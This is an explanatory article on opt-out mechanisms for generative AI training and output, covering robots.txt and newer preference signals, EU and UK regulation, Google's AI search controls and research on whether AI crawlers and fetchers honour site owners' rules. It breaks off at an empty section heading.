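# Opt-out registries for generative AI: do-not-train and do-not-generate lists

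## Where an opt-out can act on a generative model

An opt-out registry for generative AI lists works, names, faces or voices that their owners do not want generative models to train on or produce. Generative models, the programs behind chatbots and image generators, learn from billions of texts and pictures, many of which developers took from the public web without a licence. An opt-out scheme lets this practice continue but allows individual rights holders to exclude their own material.

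One kind of opt-out, do-not-train, is a request to developers to keep a work out of a model's training data. The other, do-not-generate, is a request to whoever runs a finished model not to output a given work, character, style, name, face or voice.

An objection can also be placed either with the material itself, as a preference signal, or in a separate registry. A signal can be a line in robots.txt (a text file in which a site asks named programs to stay away) or a tag inside an image file. Signals cost little because they use existing web infrastructure, but they reach only those who handle the page or file that carries them. A registry can reach a developer who has never visited the page, provided that someone pays to run it and the developer consults it.

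In the European Union, an opt-out can have legal force. Article 4 of the 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market lets anyone, including commercial developers, copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (the automated analysis of digital content) unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. For material on the public web, the directive points to machine-readable means of making this opt-out, which is legally called a rights reservation. Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting reservations, according to the European think tank Open Future (2026). It is less settled which technical forms of reservation suffice. *Who sets the consent signal* (Lawenda, 2026) notes that the European Commission had published no list of accepted protocols by October 2026. *Divergent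 Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies* (Keller, 2026) stresses that the legal effect of a stated preference depends on local law, so outside the EU it may have none.

### Five stages

Suppose an illustrator draws a heron in a yellow raincoat and posts the drawing on her website, and a stranger later asks an image generator for a heron in a raincoat. The drawing passes through five stages along the way: publication, crawling, dataset, training and output. An opt-out can act on a different party at each stage.

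At publication she can attach a signal to her site or to the image file. The signal can't block any use of the image by itself; it only states her wishes to people who find the work later. A signal in the file survives only if the companies that carry the file leave it in place, and many do not. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the stripping of metadata, the descriptive information inside a file, among the main weaknesses of such signals. Photographers and music companies complained about it in the consultation behind the report.

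The next stage is a crawler, a program that automatically fetches web pages by following links. If its operator respects her signal, the page stays out of the archive. The operator is often not an AI developer. Common Crawl, whose public archive is the main source of web data for AI training, honours robots.txt, so a site that blocks its crawler rarely enters its index, according to Lawenda. This stage is decisive for writing, because developers of language models want the text on the page. For a picture, however, a crawler of this sort saves only the page's code, which holds a link to the image file and perhaps a short description.

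The third stage uses those links and descriptions. LAION-5B, a well-known image dataset, is essentially a table of 5.8 billion rows, each with a link and a caption, as the company Spawning explained in *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping*. The table contains no pictures, so a developer has to download each file from the server that holds it, and the downloading program would not normally consult robots.txt at that point. The table also doesn't record the page where each link appeared, so anything the illustrator wrote on that page is lost. The file at a given address can change as well. For example, a link that once led to a cactus may later lead to a platypus.

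Two parties could still act on an opt-out here. The compiler of the dataset could delete the row, and the developer could check every row against a registry before downloading. Spawning built its Do Not Train Registry for such checks by developers. The company says in *In the EU, Opt-outs Are the Way Forward* that the training datasets for the image models Stable Diffusion 3 and Stable Cascade left out images on that list. A registry has an advantage over a signal here because, as the UK Government observes, it can block a work that is already in the dataset, whatever metadata the file carried when it was collected.

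To train a typical image generator, the developer adds noise to each picture in steps and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts that noise well. The finished model has no separate file for each picture that could be deleted. Keller (2024), in *Considerations for opt-out compliance policies by AI model developers*, concluded that developers could not, with the technology of the time, remove a work from a finished model. Every model therefore has a cut-off date after which new opt-outs have no effect on it. Keller wanted developers to set that date as close as possible to the start of training and publish it with the model.

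A model can finish training long before its release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, as Ed Newton-Rex, a composer and critic of opt-out schemes, points out in *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* (2024). A novelist who opted out in October 2022 would have been too late to keep their books out of that training, even though the public could not yet use the model. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy, and a later opt-out will not remove those copies.

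Other companies train finished models further on their own material, so the illustrator has more people to contact. Some developers also train new models on the output of old ones, so the heron may influence a model whose developer never had a copy of it. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) points out that by the second or third generation, nobody can trace whose work was behind the data.

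The last stage is generation, when a user types a request and the model produces a picture. The company running the service can refuse the request, or compare the finished picture with a list and withhold it if it matches. These checks work regardless of what happened during training, and the company that must honor the opt-out may not be the one that trained the model. If a user runs an open-weight model at home, no company is there to apply them.

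Some uses fall between the last two stages. An AI search assistant may fetch the illustrator's page when a user asks a question and use it to answer, without training on it. A do-not-train instruction, read literally, does not cover this. Keller reports that in a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, publishers wanted a standard opt-out vocabulary to cover such uses. AI developers opposed this, and some public-interest participants feared that it would give site owners more control over public material than copyright ever had.

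### Do-not-train and do-not-generate

A generative model can produce an artistic style that its developer kept out of the training data, as Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) showed in *Opt-In Art*. They trained an image generator on about 9.1 million photographs, after filtering out pictures that contained art. They inspected 10,000 of the remaining images by hand and found no paintings, though 0.7% contained some other kind of artwork. They then trained a small add-on for each of 17 artists, using between 9 and 50 paintings per artist.

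Participants saw real works by an artist and chose which of two generated images matched the style better. They chose the new system over Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 76.2% of comparisons, even though Stable Diffusion 1.4 had trained on a great deal of art and received the artist's name in the prompt. Exposure to art still helped, since the new system won only 31.5% of comparisons against a stronger style-copying method built on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

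The add-on did learn from the artist's paintings, but the experiment separates the role of the large model's developer from that of the person who adapts it. Even if the developer honoured every painter's do-not-train request, a user with two dozen images could still obtain the style in about an afternoon. Ren and colleagues concede that restricting training data may not be enough to protect artistic styles.

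Even though a developer may have trained on the heron a hundred times, a filter outside the model can still stop the picture from reaching the user. That might satisfy the illustrator if she is worried about counterfeit prints, but not if she objects to a company profiting from her work without asking her, because the filter doesn't undo the training.

Do-not-train and do-not-generate instructions can conflict. To block a picture, a company needs something to compare its output with, usually a copy of the work or a code computed from it. Keller cites output filters, and further training that teaches a model to resist requests for infringing material, as cases where machine learning on protected works serves the rights holder. Taken literally, a ban on all automated analysis of a work would prevent a company from building a filter to protect it.

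Under EU law, a rights reservation applies to acts of copying, and on Keller's reading it does not extend to the use of a model after training. It therefore supports do-not-train requests, while do-not-generate requests need another legal basis or the company's goodwill.

### Copies the illustrator does not control

The example so far has assumed that the heron picture is at only one web address, but successful pictures are usually at several. Suppose it is now on her own site, which she controls, and in nine places she doesn't control: a portfolio platform, the online edition of the magazine that commissioned it, a bookshop's advertisement, two blogs, three social media posts by admirers, and a site that offers free wallpapers.

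A location-based opt-out is tied to a web address and covers only the copy stored there. If ten copies of an artist's work are online and she blocks AI crawlers from her own site, she covers only one of them, which may achieve little. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy independently has a one-in-five chance of ending up in a given dataset. With all ten copies exposed, the chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89.3%. With her own site closed, it is 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 86.6%, a reduction of 2.7 percentage points.

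Newton-Rex treats this as the fatal flaw of opt-outs and cites his own work as an example. His music and writing are spread across streaming services, social networks, sheet-music sites, newspapers and journals, and probably other places he has forgotten. The objection is strongest for people whose work appears in many places. It applies less to a newspaper that publishes mainly on its own site, although readers also post screenshots of its articles. Keller therefore recommends location-based methods for text native to the web, because it changes often and is hard to label piece by piece. For images, recordings and books, Keller recommends methods tied to the individual item.

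A work-based opt-out is tied to the content and is meant to cover every copy. Tags inside a file do this only partly, because they cover only copies that are made from the tagged file and keep the tag. If a magazine received an untagged version, or a social network removed the metadata, the tag doesn't cover those copies. Technical writers usually class such tags as "unit-based", as *Content ARCs* (2025) does, because they attach to a single item wherever it goes.

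The alternative is to compute a short code, or fingerprint, from how the picture looks and put it on a central list. A developer computes a fingerprint for each image in a dataset and checks the list for a match, so it no longer matters where the image came from. This method needs a registry because the fingerprint itself contains no information about permission. Preiss (July 2026) reported in *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* that a study for the European Commission had found an EU-wide registry feasible and proposed a pilot.

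A central registry is not necessarily work-based. Spawning's list recorded the web addresses of media files, so the owner of a picture with ten addresses had to register all ten. It covered more than robots.txt because owners could list addresses on sites they did not run, but they had to find those addresses first. The list also depended on Spawning, and Keller reports that it has been out of service since the company apparently ceased operating in summer 2025.

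### Three questions for any mechanism

Anyone designing an opt-out, whether a line in a file or an international database, has to decide who may list an item, how the developer finds a match, and who can check that the developer acted on it.

The person who sets an opt-out is often not the person who made the work. In a survey of 3.4 million websites in five European countries, Lawenda found that the default settings of platforms and hosting companies accounted for between 15% and 78% of opt-outs, depending on the country. In a registry, a stranger could list a work as easily as its maker could. Identity checks would deter false claims, but Keller sees a tension between any such checks and a directive that gives every rights holder the right to object. The registry in the Commission's study would not decide who owns a work, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators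 backed in new study*.

Different matching methods make different errors. Matching by address is exact but misses every copy held elsewhere. Matching by fingerprint finds many of those copies, and the Wolters Kluwer article *TDM registry* claims that a layered fingerprint can recognise a work after compression, cropping and minor edits. Newton-Rex answers that recognition systems fail on heavier changes and on parts of a larger whole, such as the lyrics in a recording or a photographed text. Both claims can be true because they concern different kinds of copies. Matching is harder still at the output stage, because the company may have to decide whether a new picture is close enough to the heron to count as a match.

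The illustrator cannot see the training data to check whether a developer honoured her opt-out. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data, including the main public datasets they used, but the UK Government explains that the summary need not list individual works. She may therefore learn that a developer used a dataset containing her drawing, but be unable to tell whether it skipped the drawing.

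## Signals on websites and in files: robots.txt and its extensions

Most opt-outs on websites are lines in robots.txt. Web developers introduced the format in 1994 to keep crawlers out of parts of a site, and it now carries more than 93% of the opt-outs in each of the five countries that Lawenda surveyed. The illustrator with the heron picture could put this file at the root of her site:

```
User-agent: *
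Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Disallow: /sketches/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
```

Each group of rules opens with a `User-agent` line, which names a crawler. The asterisk stands for every crawler that has no group of its own. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, introduced the `Content-Signal` line to cover how a page may be used after a crawler has fetched it. Here it means that search engines may use the pages but nobody should train AI models on them. `Disallow: /sketches/` is a request for crawlers to stay out of that folder, and the rest of the site remains open.

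GPTBot is OpenAI's crawler for collecting training data. Every path on a site begins with a slash, so `Disallow: /` blocks GPTBot from the whole site. A crawler that has its own group of rules ignores the general group, which can surprise site owners. If the illustrator had blocked GPTBot only from `/shop/`, it could still have fetched her sketches, because the rule about sketches is in the general group.

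Site owners can use the Google-Extended token in robots.txt to ask Google not to use their pages for its Gemini models outside search. No crawler has that name, so Google's ordinary crawler, Googlebot, fetches the pages. The token doesn't affect whether a page appears in Google Search or in the AI summaries there, as Southern explains in *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* (2026).

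### Crawlers that the list misses

A blocklist covers only the crawlers its writer knew about. A company may launch a new crawler later, and a developer using an ordinary scraping tool may not give it a recognisable name. Spawning's *One Size Does Not Fit All* points out that a large rights holder may have to update the rules on hundreds of websites whenever a new crawler appears.

In *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for news media, compared the robots.txt files of about 500 publishers with a list of 63 crawler names. It found that 38.1% of the publishers block OpenAI's GPTBot, but only 13.4% block DeepSeekBot and 6.3% block xAI's Grok. Outdated robots.txt files probably explain much of the gap, because a publisher that blocks OpenAI has no obvious reason to admit DeepSeek. Five of the listed names belong to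 Anthropic, and their block rates range from 37.5% for ClaudeBot to 18.3% for Claude-User. Some of that difference may be deliberate, because Claude-User fetches pages when a person asks a question, and a publisher may want to appear in the answer.

Many site owners also overlook Common Crawl, whose archive supplies many AI developers. Lawenda found that among sites that block AI crawlers by name, the share that also block Common Crawl's CCBot ranges from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland. The other sites let Common Crawl archive their pages, and the companies they block can get the pages from there.

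An owner can reverse the method by blocking every crawler with the asterisk and then admitting chosen search engines by name. This keeps new AI crawlers out if they respect the file. It also keeps out researchers, web archives and any search engine the owner forgot to list.

### Signals that name a use

Blocking a crawler is a crude way to object to AI training, because one crawler can collect pages for several purposes. CCBot, for example, also gathers material for research and archiving. Several newer signals therefore let publishers specify which uses they accept or refuse.

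| Signal | What it attaches to | Uses it can name |
|---|---|---|
| TDMRep | A file on the site, an HTTP header (information a server sends along with a page), a web page or an e-book | Text and data mining as a whole |
| Content Signals | A line in robots.txt | Search, input to an AI system, AI training |
| RSL | A licence file linked from robots.txt | The three uses in Content Signals, AI indexing, all AI uses and others |
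| ai.txt | A file at the root of the site | AI training, by type of media and by folder |
| noai and noimageai | An HTTP header or a tag in a web page | AI use of all content, or of images only |
| IPTC/PLUS | Metadata inside an image | Data mining, AI training, generative AI training |
| C2PA/CAWG | A provenance record inside a media file | Data mining, AI training, generative AI training, input to an AI system |

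None of these signals can express a do-not-generate request. The illustrator can use them to refuse training on her heron illustration, but not to ask an image service to stop producing herons in her style.

The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) has the broadest single term. It predates the widespread use of generative AI and matches the EU exception for text and data mining. A publisher who welcomes statistical research but refuses AI training cannot make that distinction in the reservation itself, but can link to a policy that describes available licences.

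Cloudflare introduced Content Signals in September 2025. It separates training from `ai-input`, which covers a chatbot reading a page to answer a question. The illustrator left `ai-input` out of her file, so she has stated no preference about it.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets a publisher set a price or other licence terms. The RSL collective published a first version in July 2025 using terms from an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft, then aligned its list of terms with Cloudflare's in September. Keller found that RSL had the widest vocabulary of any scheme by the end of 2025, but objects that it treats access to public pages as a transaction. Such a system favours organisations with the staff to manage licences and payments, and it may give site owners more control than copyright does. Keller co-edits the IETF draft and so has a stake in the comparison, but the objection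 is still serious because many site owners do not hold the rights to the material they publish.

Spawning designed ai.txt for link-based image datasets such as LAION-5B. A program downloading the images would first read the file on the server that hosts each one. This would work even if the dataset had taken the link from someone else's page, and the server would not have to send files that the developer later discards. Keller lists ai.txt as discontinued, and the IPTC found the file at only three publishers.

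The `noai` tags began in 2022 at DeviantArt, an online art community, and no standards body has adopted them. But img2dataset, a widely used program for downloading image datasets, respects such headers by default. Users can turn this setting off.

The IPTC/PLUS field is a standard entry in an image's metadata. The C2PA/CAWG assertion is part of a C2PA manifest, a record of a media file's origin and editing history. The assertion can either permit or refuse training. Websites often strip such data. X and Pinterest, for example, both removed the C2PA manifests from media that Spawning posted. Artists also have to add the signal to each file and re-upload any picture already online.

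### The search for one vocabulary

A developer who wants to respect all these signals has to work out which terms mean the same thing. In January 2025, the IETF approved a working group on AI preferences (AIPREF) to write two documents, one defining a common vocabulary and the other explaining how to attach preferences to web content. The group aimed to finish by August 2025, when the EU's duties for general-purpose AI models took effect.

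In May 2025 the group adopted a draft based on a proposal by Keller's organisation, Open Future. Progress stopped after a meeting in London that July. One obstacle was the dispute over whether the vocabulary should cover how models use pages after training. Publishers wanted this mainly so they could refuse summaries that replace visits to their sites.

Publishers also asked for a way to stay in search results while refusing AI uses of their pages. Developers that run search engines answered that ordinary search now depends on AI throughout, so they could not offer it to a site that refused every AI use, including training. The dispute is partly about which AI uses count as search. A search engine may train a model on a page only to rank it better, and few publishers would object to that. But a broad exemption for search could also allow the summaries that publishers wanted to refuse.

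The group also disagreed about a catch-all category modelled on the EU definition of text and data mining. Supporters pointed out that generative AI had arrived too quickly for rights holders to object before developers had trained on their work. A catch-all, they argued, would let rights holders refuse the next such use in advance. Critics answered that a refusal this broad would also stop legitimate uses that the rights holder had never considered.

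A code of practice published by the European Commission in July 2025 made agreement harder. Its signatories promise to follow robots.txt and certain later versions of the standard, and some participants concluded that the EU might turn whatever they wrote into a legal duty. Keller considers this a misreading, since the vocabulary is not a new version of robots.txt, but the concern made some members more cautious.

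After meetings in Zurich and Montreal also failed to produce consensus, the chairs removed the most disputed categories. IETF minutes show that the group was working through the remaining issues in March 2026 and hoped for new proposals at an April meeting in Toronto. On 19 August 2026 the editors published another draft, Keller and Thomson (2026), *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*. It has two categories and opens with a warning that no part of the text reflects consensus. The revised target for both documents was also August 2026, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*.

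The `train-ai` category covers changing the learned parameters of a model that generates synthetic content. The `search` category covers applications whose main purpose is to direct people to the original page. Search results must link to that page, and any excerpts must help the user judge whether the page is relevant. Permission for search extends to training models used only for search, but it excludes summaries.

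Suppose a newspaper publishes the preference `train-ai=n, search=y`, and a search company uses an already trained model to summarize one of the newspaper's articles. Writing the summary does not change the model's parameters, so `train-ai` does not apply, and the definition of `search` excludes such summaries. The newspaper's preference about the summary is therefore "unknown", and the draft does not specify what the company should do. The smaller vocabulary was easier to write, but it has no term for this use, which is the one publishers most wanted to refuse.

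Under the draft, if two statements about the same file conflict, the more restrictive one applies unless some other arrangement resolves the conflict. The draft's notation is incompatible with Cloudflare's. A program written for the IETF format would find no preference in `ai-train=no`, because it looks for the label `train-ai` and the value `n`.

### Staying in search without the AI summary

Publishers cared so much about the search category because Google uses the same crawled pages for its search results and its AI search features. AI Overviews are summaries above the links, and AI Mode answers questions in a conversation. A publisher who blocked Googlebot would disappear from both the summaries and the search results, and Google-Extended did not cover AI Overviews or AI Mode. The IPTC notes that an older tag, `nosnippet`, kept a page's text out of both features. But it also removed the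 extract under the search link, which helps readers decide whether to click.

In October 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having strategic market status in general search, which allowed the CMA to set rules for Google's conduct. Under the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), imposed on 3 June, Google must let publishers withhold search content from both training and grounding (giving a model retrieved pages to base its answer on). Google may not lower a site's position in ordinary results because its publisher used this control. Most of the requirement took effect on 3 December 2026, and Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers exclude individual pages from grounding in search.

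Google argued that page-level control would force it to crawl sites constantly. The CMA found no evidence for this and kept the requirement, partly because a publisher may be able to withdraw some pages but not a whole site. The CMA rejected publishers' request for separate controls over AI Overviews and AI Mode, reasoning that the extra choices would add complexity and that publishers could make meaningful decisions without them.

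The requirement does not oblige Google to remove material that it added to a model before the publisher opted out. Google may not get around the control by, for example, paying another company to crawl the site, but it may obtain opted-out pages from open-source datasets. The CMA reasoned that these datasets are available to anyone. Several publishers objected that this exception could make their opt-out ineffective.

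Google announced a control for opting out of its AI search features on the day of the CMA's decision and made it available worldwide on 31 August. The control is a setting in Search Console, Google's service for site owners, and not a signal on the website, so other companies cannot read it. PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* says that the setting applies to a whole property and that sites are included by default. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* says that the company will not use the choice as a ranking signal elsewhere in search, and that sites that opt out will receive no traffic from the AI features.

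Losing that traffic may deter publishers even if Google keeps its promise about rankings. If one newspaper withdraws, Google can still summarise the same event from its competitors' reports, and their links will appear beside the summary. In November the head of one publishing company said "Everyone is holding off", as Abu-Fadel reports in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (2026). Publishers knew how often their pages appeared in AI features but not how many readers then clicked through. The CMA gave Google until 3 December to supply UK publishers with the click figures.

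In July, the European Commission sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether the control is useful to them, according to *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026). Responses were due by 28 August. The questions included whether publishers planned to opt out and what would persuade them to do so.

### How many sites opt out

About half of the publishers in the IPTC's survey block at least one AI crawler, and 24.2% block more than 20. Newer formats are rare, and the survey found a TDMRep file at only nine publishers and an RSL licence at two. Only 4% of the publishers that block GPTBot also have a TDMRep file, so a developer who checked only for TDMRep would miss nearly all these refusals.

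News publishers are unusual, however. Lawenda surveyed ordinary websites, using every domain that Common Crawl had recorded for Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany over three months of 2026, plus some older records for Poland. In October 2026 a crawler tried them all and reached 3,445,751 sites. Lawenda counted a site as opting out if it barred a named AI crawler from the whole site, published a signal such as `ai-train=no`, or refused in words in one of a few standard files.

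Only 45,837 sites, or about 1.3%, opted out. The share ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Popular sites opted out far more often. Of the 131 German sites among the world's 10,000 most popular, 31.3% had an opt-out. Surveys of well-known websites therefore overstate how common opt-outs are on the web as a whole.

The national figures are probably too low, because most sites that block Common Crawl are missing from its lists. To measure the error, Lawenda also drew 10,000 random domains from the official Slovak registry. Of those that responded, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list for Slovakia. Only the Slovak registry publishes its full list, so the size of the error in the other four countries is unknown.

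### Whose choice a default records

Companies that build or host websites set many of these opt-outs. IdoSell, a Polish platform for online shops, blocks AI crawlers unless the merchant changes a setting, and 95.2% of its shops block them. Shoptet, a Czech platform, preselects `ai-train=no`, and between 60% and 67% of its shops in the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Hungary include that line.

Very few sites use settings that their owners have to switch on. Cloudflare offers to manage a customer's robots.txt and add AI blocks to it, but only 0.32% to 2.09% of the sites it serves in the five countries use this option. On Squarespace, a website builder, the figure is 0.19%.

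One company can therefore change the statistics of a whole country. Lawenda compared archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops and found the line had appeared on 23 of them between August and September 2026, which suggests a single software update. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%, close to that of the other countries. The Common Crawl lists exaggerate the role of defaults, though, because they leave out many sites whose owners chose to block CCBot. In the random Slovak sample, defaults produced 30% of opt-outs, compared with 71% on the list.

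If the bookshop that advertises with the heron picture runs on Shoptet, its page may now carry a do-not-train signal that neither the bookseller nor the illustrator requested. If the shop runs on Squarespace, the page probably carries no signal, even if the illustrator strongly objects to AI training. A developer cannot tell from `ai-train=no` alone whether the artist, the shop or the platform made the decision. Keller and Thomson warn that a preference in robots.txt identifies only the server as its source.

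Lawenda calls this delegated consent. A protective default helps people who would object to AI training but would never find the setting, but it also applies to shop owners who might welcome training. A platform that changes its default can make thousands of small shops more or less visible to AI assistants. The study did not survey owners' preferences, so the high figures for IdoSell and Shoptet could reflect agreement, indifference or ignorance of the setting. For the same reason, the low figures for Cloudflare and Squarespace do not show that the other owners consent to training.

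It is not yet settled whether a platform's default setting legally counts as the rights holder's own reservation. A platform could avoid some of the doubt by asking each customer to choose when they set up a site, as Cloudflare has done for new domains since July 2025. That would record the site owner's wishes, but an illustrator whose picture appears on a bookshop's site would still have no say.

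## Whether AI crawlers obey robots.txt

Nothing on the web enforces robots.txt, so a rule works only if the crawler's operator reads the file and acts on it. Compliance depends a good deal on the bot's purpose, and AI companies run three kinds. OpenAI has one of each: GPTBot collects pages for training, OAI-SearchBot builds an index for ChatGPT's search results, and ChatGPT-User opens a page when a user asks a question. A do-not-train request mainly concerns crawlers like GPTBot, though some publishers want to refuse all three.

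### Crawlers that collect training data

In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested named crawlers on two small websites of their own. One site's robots.txt barred all crawlers with a wildcard (*), and the other's barred AI crawlers by name. The researchers linked to both sites from their own pages and waited from September 2024 to March 2025.

Of the five training crawlers that visited the test sites, four respected robots.txt: GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot, Common Crawl's CCBot and Meta-ExternalAgent. The fifth, Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, fetched the file and ignored it. Twelve other crawlers on the researchers' list, including PerplexityBot, never visited, so the test did not measure their compliance. An operator may also treat a large news archive differently from two obscure test sites.

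Even so, the result is better than artists expect. The same team surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Of that group, 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it. One artist asked why companies that ignore copyright would heed "a polite notice on a website". Yet 75% of those who understood the researchers' explanation said they would probably use the file.

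Few of the artists could easily disallow AI crawlers in robots.txt. The team examined 1,182 artists' websites and found more than 78% of them on eight hosting services. Of these services, only Wix's paid version let customers edit robots.txt directly. Squarespace offered a simple switch to disallow AI crawlers, and 17% of the artists there had turned it on. That is far above the share Lawenda later found among Squarespace sites in general, but well below the share of artists who said they wanted such a control.

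### Search crawlers and fetchers

The evidence on AI search crawlers is mixed. The three that visited Liu and colleagues' sites (OAI-SearchBot, Amazonbot and Applebot) all obeyed robots.txt. But earlier log research, as summarised in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026), found that AI search crawlers rarely check robots.txt and that scrapers in general comply less as the rules get stricter. Both findings may be right, since Liu and colleagues saw search crawlers from only three companies, all large.

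Fetchers that act for a user have the worst record. In November 2024, Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Meta's assistant to open pages on the two test sites, and both assistants' fetchers read robots.txt and obeyed it. But when the team tested 23 fetchers that outside developers ran for add-on apps in ChatGPT's store, 20 never requested robots.txt, and only one both fetched the file correctly and obeyed it.

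OpenAI has since changed its approach. Between September and November 2026, Chen and colleagues asked several AI services about pages on two websites they ran. A different tag in the web address for each service let them recognise its requests whatever name the fetcher gave. Anthropic's Claude-User had read robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. ChatGPT-User never requested the file, and the researchers saw no request for it that they could attribute to xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok.

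Both test sites allowed every crawler, so no fetcher broke a rule in this experiment. But a fetcher that never reads robots.txt can't follow its rules unless another crawler from the same company supplies a copy.

TollBit, a company that monitors bots for publishers, has measured compliance on sites that have robots.txt rules. PPC Land reports that in TollBit's count for the first half of 2026, roughly 15% of identified page-fetching agents in Europe reached pages that robots.txt disallowed. A year earlier, TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* reported that 13.26% of requests from all AI bots bypassed robots.txt, up from 3.3%. The 2025 and 2026 figures can't be compared directly, because the first covers all AI bots and the second covers only page fetchers in Europe.

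TollBit also sells publishers access controls, including a paywall for bots that it advertises beside its *State of the Bots* reports. It therefore benefits when publishers lose trust in robots.txt, and the sites it monitors are not a random sample of the web. Its figures are still consistent with what Chen and colleagues saw on sites where they controlled every page.

OpenAI says that because a person starts each ChatGPT-User visit, "robots.txt rules may not apply". On its view, ChatGPT-User resembles a web browser, which isn't expected to check robots.txt before opening a page. Anthropic makes no such exception for Claude-User. The robots.txt standard doesn't settle the matter, because it defines rules for crawlers and doesn't mention fetches that a user triggers.

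Chen and colleagues used one account to ask AI services about a web page, then used a second account to ask about a different detail on the same page. OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's services could all answer the second question without fetching the page again. A visit made for one person can therefore supply answers to many others, much as a search index does.

Fetchers and search crawlers also make up a growing part of the traffic. Their share of requests from OpenAI's three named bots rose from 19% in January 2026 to 48% in November, according to SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report*. GPTBot's compliance with robots.txt therefore covers a shrinking share of OpenAI's requests.

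### What a server log cannot show

Most studies of compliance identify visitors by their user-agent, a name that a program sends with each request. The program's operator can set it to any name. If an unknown scraper uses the name GPTBot and ignores robots.txt, the site owner will blame OpenAI.

Checking which network a request came from filters out many that impersonate known crawlers. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026), a study of one website's logs, counted only assistant fetches that Cloudflare had verified. It found no verified visit from Perplexity-User, the fetcher of the AI search company Perplexity. Such a filter can discard genuine visits if the verification service doesn't recognise the operator. Timing also causes errors, because some crawlers keep a copy of robots.txt for a while and a visit soon after a rule change may reflect the old file.

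An AI company's fetcher can also look like a human reader. In Chen and colleagues' logs, xAI's fetcher looked like an ordinary browser on a Mac. It sent a median of six requests per question, and its requests came from more than a thousand networks. The researchers checked 100 of these requests by hand and found that only 38 came from hosting companies. Without the tags in the addresses, a site owner would have had little reason to connect the requests with xAI.

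In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a way to trace visitors that hide their identity. They built 20 websites about invented people and companies, and showed each visitor a different version of the facts. If the illustrator did this, her page might list her home as Leeds for Googlebot and as Cardiff for a visitor calling itself Chrome. If a chatbot later says she lives in Cardiff, it probably got the page through the second visitor.

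Chance matches are unlikely because each planted fact had at least 1,000 possible values. A chatbot would guess one correctly at most about once in 1,000 tries, and two independent ones at most about once in a million. The researchers disregarded any link that rested on a single fact from a single website.

In March and April 2026, researchers questioned 22 chatbots, and 18 repeated facts that the researchers had planted on websites. Six repeated facts that the sites had given only to visitors that identified themselves as web browsers. One of these six, the Chinese chatbot Kimi, appeared to rotate through a long list of names. Ten chatbots repeated facts given to the crawlers of Google, Bing or the smaller search engine Brave, though often a different company ran the chatbot.

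Grok and Perplexity, for example, returned facts that the sites had given to Googlebot, and network records showed that the visits came from Google. Perplexity can therefore still get a publisher's content through Google's search results even if the publisher blocks PerplexityBot. To prevent this, the publisher might have to leave Google Search.

Seiden and colleagues then tested whether site owners can withdraw content that has already been crawled. They took half the sites offline and put a robots.txt file barring all crawlers on the other half. Over the following two weeks, 12 of the 18 chatbots still returned content from both groups. DuckDuckGo's chatbot, Duck.ai, stopped in both cases and resumed once the sites reopened. The pages were already in search indexes and caches, so the other chatbots' answers don't prove that any crawler broke the new rule. Still, an owner who adds a rule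 can't expect existing copies to disappear within two weeks. The team did not test sites that had barred crawlers from the start.

A developer can also pay a scraping company to collect pages. TollBit (2026) keeps an index of these companies and notes that many do not follow robots.txt by default. A server log may record the scraping company's visit but won't identify the developer.

### The dispute between Cloudflare and Perplexity

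These gaps in the evidence were central to a public dispute in August 2025, when Cloudflare reported that Perplexity was fetching pages from sites that had barred its declared crawler. *terms.txt* (2026) summarises Cloudflare's finding that the requests used undeclared names and came from a rotating set of networks.

Perplexity rejected the accusation. It said Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, a service that rents out automated browsers, for Perplexity's own. It also argued that an assistant opening a page at a user's request is not crawling, and that sites should not treat it as a crawler.

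The first part of this reply raises the factual question of who sent the requests. Outsiders can't easily answer it, because a disguised request carries no reliable sign of its sender. Cloudflare sees a great deal of traffic, but it also has a commercial interest in the matter because it sells protection against bots.

Liu and colleagues note that Perplexity had openly said its user-triggered fetcher ignores robots.txt, as Meta said of one of its own fetchers. That position might excuse a declared fetcher that opens a barred page, but it wouldn't excuse using a false name, because site owners have to be able to recognise such visits to refuse them.

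Later evidence doesn't settle the case. In the spring of 2026, Seiden and colleagues traced Perplexity's answers only to PerplexityBot and Googlebot, and not to any visitor that identified itself as a browser. But their sites had been open to all crawlers for two months before the researchers asked their first questions, so Perplexity had no need to disguise its crawlers.

### Turning the request into a barrier

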